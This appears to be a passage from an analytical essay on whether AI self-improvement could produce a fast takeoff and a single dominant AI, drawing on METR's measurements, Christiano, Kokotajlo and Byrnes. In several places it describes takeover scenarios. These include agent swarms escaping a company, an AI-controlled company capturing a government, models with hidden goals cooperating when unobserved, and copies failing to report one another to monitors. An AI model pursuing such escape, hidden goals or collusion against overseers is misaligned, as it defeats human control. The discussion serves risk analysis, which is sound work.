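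Anthropic also tested research judgment. It found 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had another model compare their suggestions with what the researcher did. The best model's suggestion was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The models had improved, but they were still much worse than good researchers at their best.

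Favaro and Clark replied that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, which requires little inspiration. They described one future in which people keep setting the direction while AI does the rest, and another in which AI builds its own successors. They thought the evidence pointed to the first and wrote that the second was not inevitable.

### An outside team at Anthropic

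These figures come from a company measuring itself. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests advanced AI models, attempted an independent measurement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

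METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Anthropic's scores on METR's main measure, an index that combines many tests, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other companies, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

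Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research and thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. The rise in the index is therefore better established than its cause.

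Even if METR is right on both points, a doubling of the pace would not by itself amount to a fast takeoff. If getting from human-level AI to superintelligence would take five years at the old rate, it would take two and a half years at twice that rate. Getting there in three months would require 20 times the old rate. A single doubling is also consistent with *r* being either above or below 1, because adding many capable assistants speeds up research once, whether or not the improvements they find are enough to speed it up again. To tell whether *r* is above 1, METR would need to measure the pace repeatedly and separate the effect of AI labor from that of new chips, which Anthropic keeps buying.

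### Longer and more open-ended tasks

Other measurements concern what AI can do without help. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Favaro and Clark report time horizons on software tasks of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

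A constant doubling time means exponential growth, which is not yet an explosion. But the doubling time itself has shortened from about seven months to about four, which is a better sign of acceleration. At the newer rate, time horizons grow eightfold in a year instead of a little over threefold. The examples are software tasks, however, and many research questions have no answer that a test can check.

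Anthropic also measured how often Claude succeeded at the tasks its staff gave it. On the most open-ended ones, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged each session, counting it as a success if Claude had clearly finished the job without needing correction. The rate also depends on which tasks people give Claude. It could rise because people learn what agents are good at, or stay flat while agents improve because people give them harder work.

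AI's main weakness is still choosing what to work on. Favaro and Clark report that Claude is far behind skilled people at setting goals, in both engineering and research, and they think it is unclear whether current training methods can close the gap. They suggest that AI may eventually learn research taste, as it learned to explain jokes after failing at it for a while.

Research with no people involved would also need agents that reliably judge their own results. If each generation of agents trusts mistaken reports from the last, extra research effort will produce less progress than expected for its quantity, which means a lower λ in the model. So far, the evidence shows that AI speeds up the work between ideas, but there is much weaker evidence that it can supply the ideas.

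### Naam's case against an explosion

The technology forecaster Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps improve AI, but argues in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that even fully automated research would not produce a runaway process, because the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, ideas get harder to find, and impressive test scores bring sharply diminishing returns in real research.

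If Naam's measure of strength corresponds to *r*, a loop that is five times too weak has an *r* of 0.2. By Eth and Davidson's formula, each doubling would then take 16 times as long as the last. If the first doubling took a month, the second would take 16 months and the third more than 21 years. Eth and Davidson thought that *r* was probably at least 0.5 even with fixed hardware, which is far above 0.2. The two sides probably differ in how much of the past improvement they credit to research and how much to growing budgets for chips.

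Naam's essay, published on 27 September 2026, less than six weeks before METR's assessment, argued in part that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's finding weakens that argument, though less if the right figure is 1.4 than if it is 1.9. The finding doesn't affect Naam's main point, which is about whether the loop could sustain itself, because METR measured only the current speed of progress. But the loop could be dangerous even if it can't sustain itself on fixed hardware. Companies will keep buying chips for as long as investors let them, and those chips could help AI far surpass human ability before funding runs out.

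Naam acknowledged that he could be wrong and that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found nearly all of them too slow, including those of AI researchers and of people with excellent records in forecasting world events. The main exception was company leaders, who were a little too optimistic. This is a reason to distrust confident forecasts of slow progress, but the forecasts Todd checked covered a period when people still did most of the research, so they can't show how steeply returns will diminish once AI does all of it.

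### Christiano's forecast

On 16 November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay set out the case for a gradual takeoff. Christiano now heads the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board. In the interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gives about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He puts the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if companies go ahead at full speed without precautions. When Patel asked if he meant AI might disempower humanity within the next six to 12 months, he said yes.

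His reason was the automation of AI research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as worried that automation will rapidly increase both the amount and quality of the labor that goes into improving AI. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, takes from the interview a scenario in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company takes control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the government.

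Much of this follows from what Christiano believed in 2018, although it sounds like the opposite of what he argued then. He expected an explosion at the end of a gradual takeoff, but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In 2021 he told Yudkowsky to expect AI to double the productivity of the whole research system, with further doublings after about a year, then six months, then three. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to the first doubling. If the later doublings started now and the intervals kept halving, the sequence would finish in two years. Superintelligence within one year would be faster than that, but not absurdly so for someone unsure of the numbers, and Christiano gives it only one chance in three.

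The forecast fits Christiano's 2018 test much less well. Under that test, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. At 3% annual growth, output rises by only about 13% in four years, so if superintelligence arrived in 2027 and doubled the world economy in the following year, the takeoff would be fast. If it seized control first, there might be no economic boom to measure.

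In that event, Christiano and Yudkowsky would each have been partly right. Progress in AI research had a long, visible early stage, as Christiano expected. Coding assistants were mediocre at first and then improved, and an outside group measured the acceleration. But the wider economy would have looked fairly ordinary until very late, as Yudkowsky expected. He would have been right that a gradual rise in ability would not transform the economy first, even though the basement team never appeared.

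Mowshowitz thinks that, apart from the timing, the situation Christiano describes is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. That is one commentator's impression, but it agrees with the record since 2018. Christiano had long expected superintelligence to arrive quickly once AI could do AI research. The largest change is that he now thinks that point may be months away.

### Dates, speeds and the four claims

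Most public forecasts in late 2026 were about when an explosion might happen. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and the AI researcher Ege Erdil gave around 20%. Erdil's middle estimate for when all work would be automated was 2040. Both agreed that even the lower probability called for a serious plan.

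Forecasters can expect takeoff to start late and still expect it to be fast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, told Patel that he expected AI to automate all AI research around 2030 or 2031. His middle estimate for AI that beats every human at any job was around 2033, but he thought it would probably arrive within a year once he saw fully automated AI research. Someone who put all of these dates a decade later would still expect an equally fast takeoff.

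Of the older scenario's four claims, the one about self-improvement has made the strongest return. It no longer depends on a thought experiment, since AI already writes most of Anthropic's code and METR thinks AI has sped up the company's research. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) writes that many people in AI safety have come to believe that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, and that this will quickly produce superintelligence.

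Fast takeoff has returned as a serious possibility. Under the returns model, one could happen on existing chips, and well-informed people give it substantial probabilities, but nobody has measured *r* well enough to know whether it exceeds 1. The new version would follow years of public progress, so it would surprise people much less than the old scenario, in which a small team's machine appears without warning. Some of the speeds being discussed, such as a year from automated research to superintelligence, fall between the old fast takeoff and what Christiano used to call a slow one.

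The remaining two claims have returned only in altered form. The likely starting point is now a large company with competitors close behind, rather than an unknown project. Häggström describes a scenario with billions of AI copies, which may or may not act as one, instead of the single agent Bostrom imagined.

### Data or a vivid report?

The renewed interest in AI self-improvement can help test the explanations for why interest declined earlier. If specialists follow evidence, they should have revised their views gradually as measurements arrived, whereas if they respond to what is most vivid, they should have changed their views when something striking appeared, even if it added little to what they could already have known.

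After METR's assessment, the *AI 2027* team moved its dates much closer, and others did the same. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of these changes but thinks that many of them should have come months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how quickly their research was moving. He asks what people had expected METR to find. Anyone who was fairly sure that it would confirm the companies' accounts should already have believed most of what they said.

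The August record partly supports him. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report that month said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In a private version of the same report, Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators. The public therefore learned in August that the figure was below 2 and in November that it was about 2, a difference too small to justify a large change in anyone's forecast.

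But METR also gave people who had reasonably discounted Anthropic's claims more reason to believe them. Unlike Anthropic, it had no product to sell, and it had examined the data and considered whether computing power was the real cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research.

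Suppose such a person gave even odds that the acceleration was real. If METR's finding had a 90% chance of appearing with a real acceleration and a 20% chance without one, the probability that the acceleration was real should rise from 50% to about 82%. If the person also thought superintelligence by 2029 was 40% likely with a real acceleration and 10% likely without one, that forecast should rise from 25% to about 35%. The report alone would not justify a rise from 25% to 60%.

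Timing is also mixed evidence. Specialists had returned to the subject long before November. Most of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025 already counted the automation of AI research among the worst risks. In September 2026, *Noam Brown* (Patel 2026) included an announcement that Jane Street, which had hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2011, would revisit the question in October with Kokotajlo, Erdil, Greenblatt and Jaime Sevilla. These developments followed the growing record of what AI could do and did not depend on METR's report.

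The weeks after the report look more like the availability cascade that Kuran and Sunstein described. On the day METR published, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported to a general audience that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before. Mowshowitz lists Christiano's new predictions among the prominent reactions to the report. Häggström was already expecting transformative AI sooner, and the interview with Christiano moved his expectation earlier still. Christiano knows a great deal about the subject, so his judgment is evidence. But if it rests partly on METR's report, a reader who treats the report and the interview as independent evidence counts some of it twice.

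Patel himself had argued for a year and a half that models' poor ability to learn on the job limited their usefulness. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) defends his new expectation of superintelligence by 2030 against critics who say they don't see such progress in their own work with AI. He still accepts that the old weakness makes AI less productive, so his change of mind seems to come more from evidence than from excitement.

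Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the November figure was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that extrapolating from it might put full self-improvement less than a year away. METR or someone else will probably measure the pace again. If the next figure is 1.3, people who shortened their forecasts because of the data should lengthen them again, even if the lower number gets far less attention than the doubling did.

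## Whether gradual progress rules out takeover by a single AI

People who stopped expecting a sudden jump in AI ability often also stopped expecting a single winner. They reasoned that if progress is gradual, the second-best project is never far behind the best, and the others can unite to hold the leader back. But the gap between projects is usually measured in time, and a gap of a few months matters more when AI improves faster.

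### What a lead of three months is worth

Suppose two projects follow the same path, one three months behind the other. If AI capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is 2^(3/*d*) times as capable as its rival. Capability could mean, for example, the number of equally good AI researchers a project can run on its chips.

| Time for capability to double | Leader's advantage if the lead stays at three months | Lead if it shrinks in step with the doubling time | Leader's advantage in that case |
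|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 91 days | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 46 days | 1.2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 23 days | 1.2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 8 days | 1.2 times |
| Half a month | 64 times | 4 days | 1.2 times |

A smooth takeoff can produce a single winner if the lead stays at three months while the doubling time shrinks. Capability never jumps, but the leader's advantage grows from slight to enormous. If the lead shrinks as fast as the doubling time, the advantage stays slight, however fast progress becomes.

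Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained network) anyone can download. Open models can handle tasks of a given length about 4.4 months after closed models can, and the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. Closed models can therefore handle tasks about 1.74 times as long. If the doubling time fell to one month and the lag stayed the same, they could handle tasks about 21 times as long.

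### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a "soft takeoff" could still give one project a decisive strategic advantage. He meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought that after industrialisation began, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else in technology could probably have conquered the world. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At 10 to 100 times that speed, a lead of four months to three years would be enough, and technology projects often have leads that long.

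Kokotajlo also had to explain why no country had won this way before. Britain tried to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. He argued that an AI company would have an easier task, because it would have to guard one organisation's secrets for a few years rather than a whole economy's for decades. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union did not test its own atomic bomb until four years after the United States.

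A few months later he found a serious mistake in his argument, which he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage). He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose a project has 100 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 ideas a year, so the project is a year ahead. If research speeds up tenfold, its rivals need only about five weeks to find 100 ideas, and the project must have 1,000 secret ideas to stay a year ahead.

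Kokotajlo compared the projects to two identical cars that accelerate onto a highway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. This is what happens if every project keeps all its discoveries secret, and it corresponds to the constant lead in the table. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, the effect is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally. The distance between them grows slightly, but the gap in time shrinks greatly. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

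Kokotajlo gave up part of his conclusion but still thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive advantage. Christiano had also agreed, to Kokotajlo's surprise, that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, though he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small organisations often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably already controlled by its own AI, capturing the US government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it.

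### How fast ideas, weights and staff spread

The outcome therefore depends on whether secrets leak faster as research speeds up. If AI made research a hundred times faster and changed nothing else, a one-year lead would be worth a century of progress at today's pace. If spying, hiring and conversation between researchers also became a hundred times faster, a one-year lead would be as hard to gain as a hundred-year lead is today. The result will probably fall between these two cases, because leaks depend on people and institutions that AI can't speed up as easily as research. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review made a similar point. He agreed that a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than during earlier accelerations, but he wasn't sure that slow leaks would outweigh the effect he had overlooked.

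Most of the evidence that AI ideas spread quickly comes from years when human researchers made the discoveries, published many of them and changed jobs. When AI agents do the research, a discovery may sit in records that few employees read, and the agents don't leave to join a competitor. If capability doubles every month, a person who takes three months to change jobs can only teach the new employer how to build a system an eighth as capable as the leader's current one.

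A model's weights can spread faster than ideas or staff. A thief who copies them gets the result of years of work at once, without having to understand it. This could end a developer's lead almost overnight, but only if the thief has enough chips to run the model and can repeat the theft as the leader improves.

Kokotajlo's review also notes that a project that keeps its innovations secret instead of selling them may run out of money and lose to one that sells them. This is less of a problem for today's AI companies. They sell access to their models over the internet but keep the weights and training methods secret, so they can earn money from a discovery without revealing it. Rivals can still learn something by training their own models on those models' answers.

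Some writers think the leader's advantage is bound to grow. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters believe that once AI automates AI research, even a small lead becomes impossible to overcome. The forum post *modeling the geopolitics of ai development* similarly assumes that if the best AI also improves fastest, the leader's advantage "can only grow as time goes on".

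A small lead becomes overwhelming only if returns are high and the leader's secrets don't leak. In the returns model from the previous section, suppose that nothing leaks and a rival with equal hardware begins automated research 90 days after the leader. If returns are high enough for an explosion (λ = 1.2), the leader's software is 12 times as good as the rival's when the rival starts, and 109 times as good 84 days later. If progress is slowing down (λ = 0.8), the ratio starts at about 6, falls to 4 over the same 84 days, and is below 2 after another 14 months.

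### What an advantage can win

Nobody knows how large an advantage over its rivals an AI would need to take over. If a slight advantage lets the leading AI gain resources that increase its advantage, it might not need to start far ahead. But if the others unite against it, it might need a large share of the world's resources before it could win.

Nuclear weapons make an open conquest especially difficult. In her summary of an interview on the subject, Luisa Rodriguez argues that trying to dominate a nuclear-armed country would be a huge gamble even if AI made a first strike 95% effective. Such a strike on a country with 200 warheads would leave ten. A fast takeoff could give the country less time to adapt, but AI can't help missiles reach a command bunker 700 metres underground. The computer networks that connect leaders to their weapons may be more vulnerable.

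These obstacles protect a country from a foreign attacker better than from an AI that it already uses. A system that controlled those networks, or that officials relied on for most of their information, might not need to destroy any warheads. The same is true of the company Kokotajlo describes, which captures its own government.

### Opportunities that earlier systems leave behind

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives a different reason to expect a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. His argument uses the idea of "free energy", which he takes from Yudkowsky via Christiano and which means opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken. Examples include profitable businesses nobody has started, chips nobody has hacked or secured, and people nobody has manipulated or taught to resist manipulation. More capable AIs would have more free energy available, since a superintelligence would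 see opportunities that a mediocre AI would miss.

Christiano had suggested that well-behaved AI systems could use up these opportunities before a dangerous system arrived, by already doing the profitable work, making computers harder to break into, and improving the technology of armies and police. Byrnes doubts that this would be enough. He argues that even if the world had mediocre human-level AI for five years, the first superintelligence could still outbid or crush all of those systems. Even if a stage of genius-level AI came in between, or progress came in five steps, he thinks one of the steps would still open up enough opportunities for a single system to seize control.

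Byrnes's argument depends on the number of steps to superintelligence being small, as it would be if brain-like AI arrived as suddenly as he expects. Suppose superintelligence is a million times as capable as today's AI. If the world gets there in five equal steps, each is a sixteenfold increase, and if the steps are unequal, at least one is larger than that. With twenty equal steps, each is only a doubling, and with a hundred, each is an increase of about 15%. Language models have improved in many smaller steps, with leading companies releasing somewhat better models every few months.

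Gradual progress helps prevent a takeover only if people use each generation of AI to prepare for the next. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI has found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that could let someone with limited access take control of a machine, and has drafted patches for them. Once people install the patches, a later AI can't use those flaws. But programmers had examined this software for decades, which suggests that people may have missed many exploitable flaws elsewhere.

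Defenders have other disadvantages. They have to protect every important system, while an attacker can choose the weakest. Governments may not trust even a well-behaved AI to secure their nuclear weapons, and they may forbid it to repair other people's computers without permission. An AI that ignores the law could exploit weaknesses that defenders had noticed but were not allowed to fix. Christiano's suggestion is therefore strongest for ordinary opportunities that companies already have reasons to find, such as profitable trades and known software flaws, and weaker for opportunities that no responsible person would take.

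Byrnes also considers an AI that uses a decisive advantage to secure the world's data centers and then deletes itself. No singleton would remain, but everyone's future would still have depended on what that one AI decided.

### When many copies are one agent

A company's many copies of the same model count as one agent rather than many if they would act together, but identical weights don't guarantee that they would.

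Suppose two opposing law firms use the same model. If each copy does what its client wants, the copies argue against each other and behave as two agents. Now suppose that training has also given the model a hidden goal that it pursues only when it expects to succeed. The copies might stop arguing and cooperate once they saw an opportunity. In that case, someone who had counted agents by their ordinary behavior would have wrongly expected a multi-agent world.

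Whether copies of an AI would cooperate also depends on what their goals are. If they all have the goal of bringing about the same outcome in the world, it doesn't matter which copy achieves it, and one might let itself be deleted to help the rest. But if each copy's goal is a high score on its own task, their goals differ, and one might even report another for cheating if that raised its own score.

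Copies that share a goal still have to coordinate. This is easier for them than for human conspirators, because each copy can predict what the others will do from what it would do in their place. These predictions are less reliable when the copies have different information. Copies that have spent months with different customers, and have separate memories or further training, may also come to reason differently. A company can make coordination harder by limiting what copies can send one another and by recording their messages. But if another copy of the same model reviews those records, it could share the goal and fail to report the plan. A rival company's model might be a safer reviewer.

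Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which they define as a system more capable than large organisations of people. One route is a collective of AI systems, which could reach that level even if each member was only about as intelligent as a person. The researchers estimate that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together increase the effective computing power for AI about tenfold each year. If this continued for a decade, companies could run ten billion copies of an AI system for every one they can run today.

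These collectives could take very different forms. In one, AI systems trade with each other and prices determine what each of them does, much as Hanson and Drexler imagined. In another, a central system directs copies of a single model. A human chief executive needs layers of managers because they can't talk to every employee, but an AI could exchange information directly with all its copies. Genewein and colleagues also describe "group agents", such as fully automated companies, which could have goals that differ from those of their members. A market of AI systems isn't a singleton because it has no single decision-maker, but a centrally directed collective could become one, even with billions of copies.

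The most unified collective might not be the most capable, though. Human organisations benefit from dividing up work and from employing people with different skills. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical language models can gain from working together. Today's specialised AI agents are often the same general model with different instructions, and groups of them improve results mainly by doing more work at once. If variety matters, a company that relies on copies of one model may lose ground to a more varied group.

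Different models could also cooperate. By the time of his review, Kokotajlo thought the most plausible catastrophe was a version of Christiano's sudden failure, in which powerful AI systems form a coalition and overthrow the existing order. No single system would need a lead over the others, because the coalition would only have to be stronger than the people and systems opposing it. Having several equally strong AI companies would prevent this only if their systems would not or could not cooperate.

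### Leads between developers in late 2026

No company held a public lead for long in late 2026. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind. Anthropic took the lead on 9 November with Claude Fable 5.2, but by 17 November Epoch AI had found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly tied with it.

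Two models that tie on an index can still differ on particular tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI also graded both models on tasks from its own research, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 percentage points lower than Fable 5.2. Still, near-ties between three companies would be hard to explain if one of them had methods that the others couldn't copy or replace.

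Open-weight models are a few months further back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of the best open one. On 3 December the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American one. The lag is longer in cybersecurity, which would be especially useful in a takeover. Barry puts it at six to seven months for the best open model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

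Raschka's figures also allow a rough test of whether leads shrink as progress speeds up. At release, Llama 3.1 from Meta was 71 days behind in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. In 2026, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, and Ergo was 175 days behind. These lags show no clear downward trend, although METR thinks that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed. If the lag stays constant while progress speeds up, the leaders' advantage grows. But five releases from four developers are weak evidence, and developers of open models often have fewer chips, so their lag doesn't show how quickly ideas spread between the leading companies.

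All these comparisons use models that the public can test. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from a model it had not released. Two companies can therefore appear tied while one is months ahead internally. A company that used its best model only for its own research could have the kind of hidden lead that Kokotajlo originally described.

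Computing power is harder to copy than ideas. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even with the weights of an American model, the Chinese site could run only about a fourteenth as many copies as Colossus 2. The comparison covers two sites, not two countries, but it suggests a much larger gap than the three months between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the closed model it matched. An advantage in chips, unlike a stock of secret ideas, doesn't lose its value when everyone's research speeds up.

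The evidence therefore fits Christiano's view that a country is more likely than a company to pull far ahead. A country's lead need not lead to a single AI taking over, because the leading country has several companies with competing models. But its government could merge those companies, and *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* predicts that a race between superpowers would bring heavy state involvement, perhaps including national projects. A merged project could run copies of one model on most of the country's AI chips, with no domestic rival of similar strength to check what the copies were doing.
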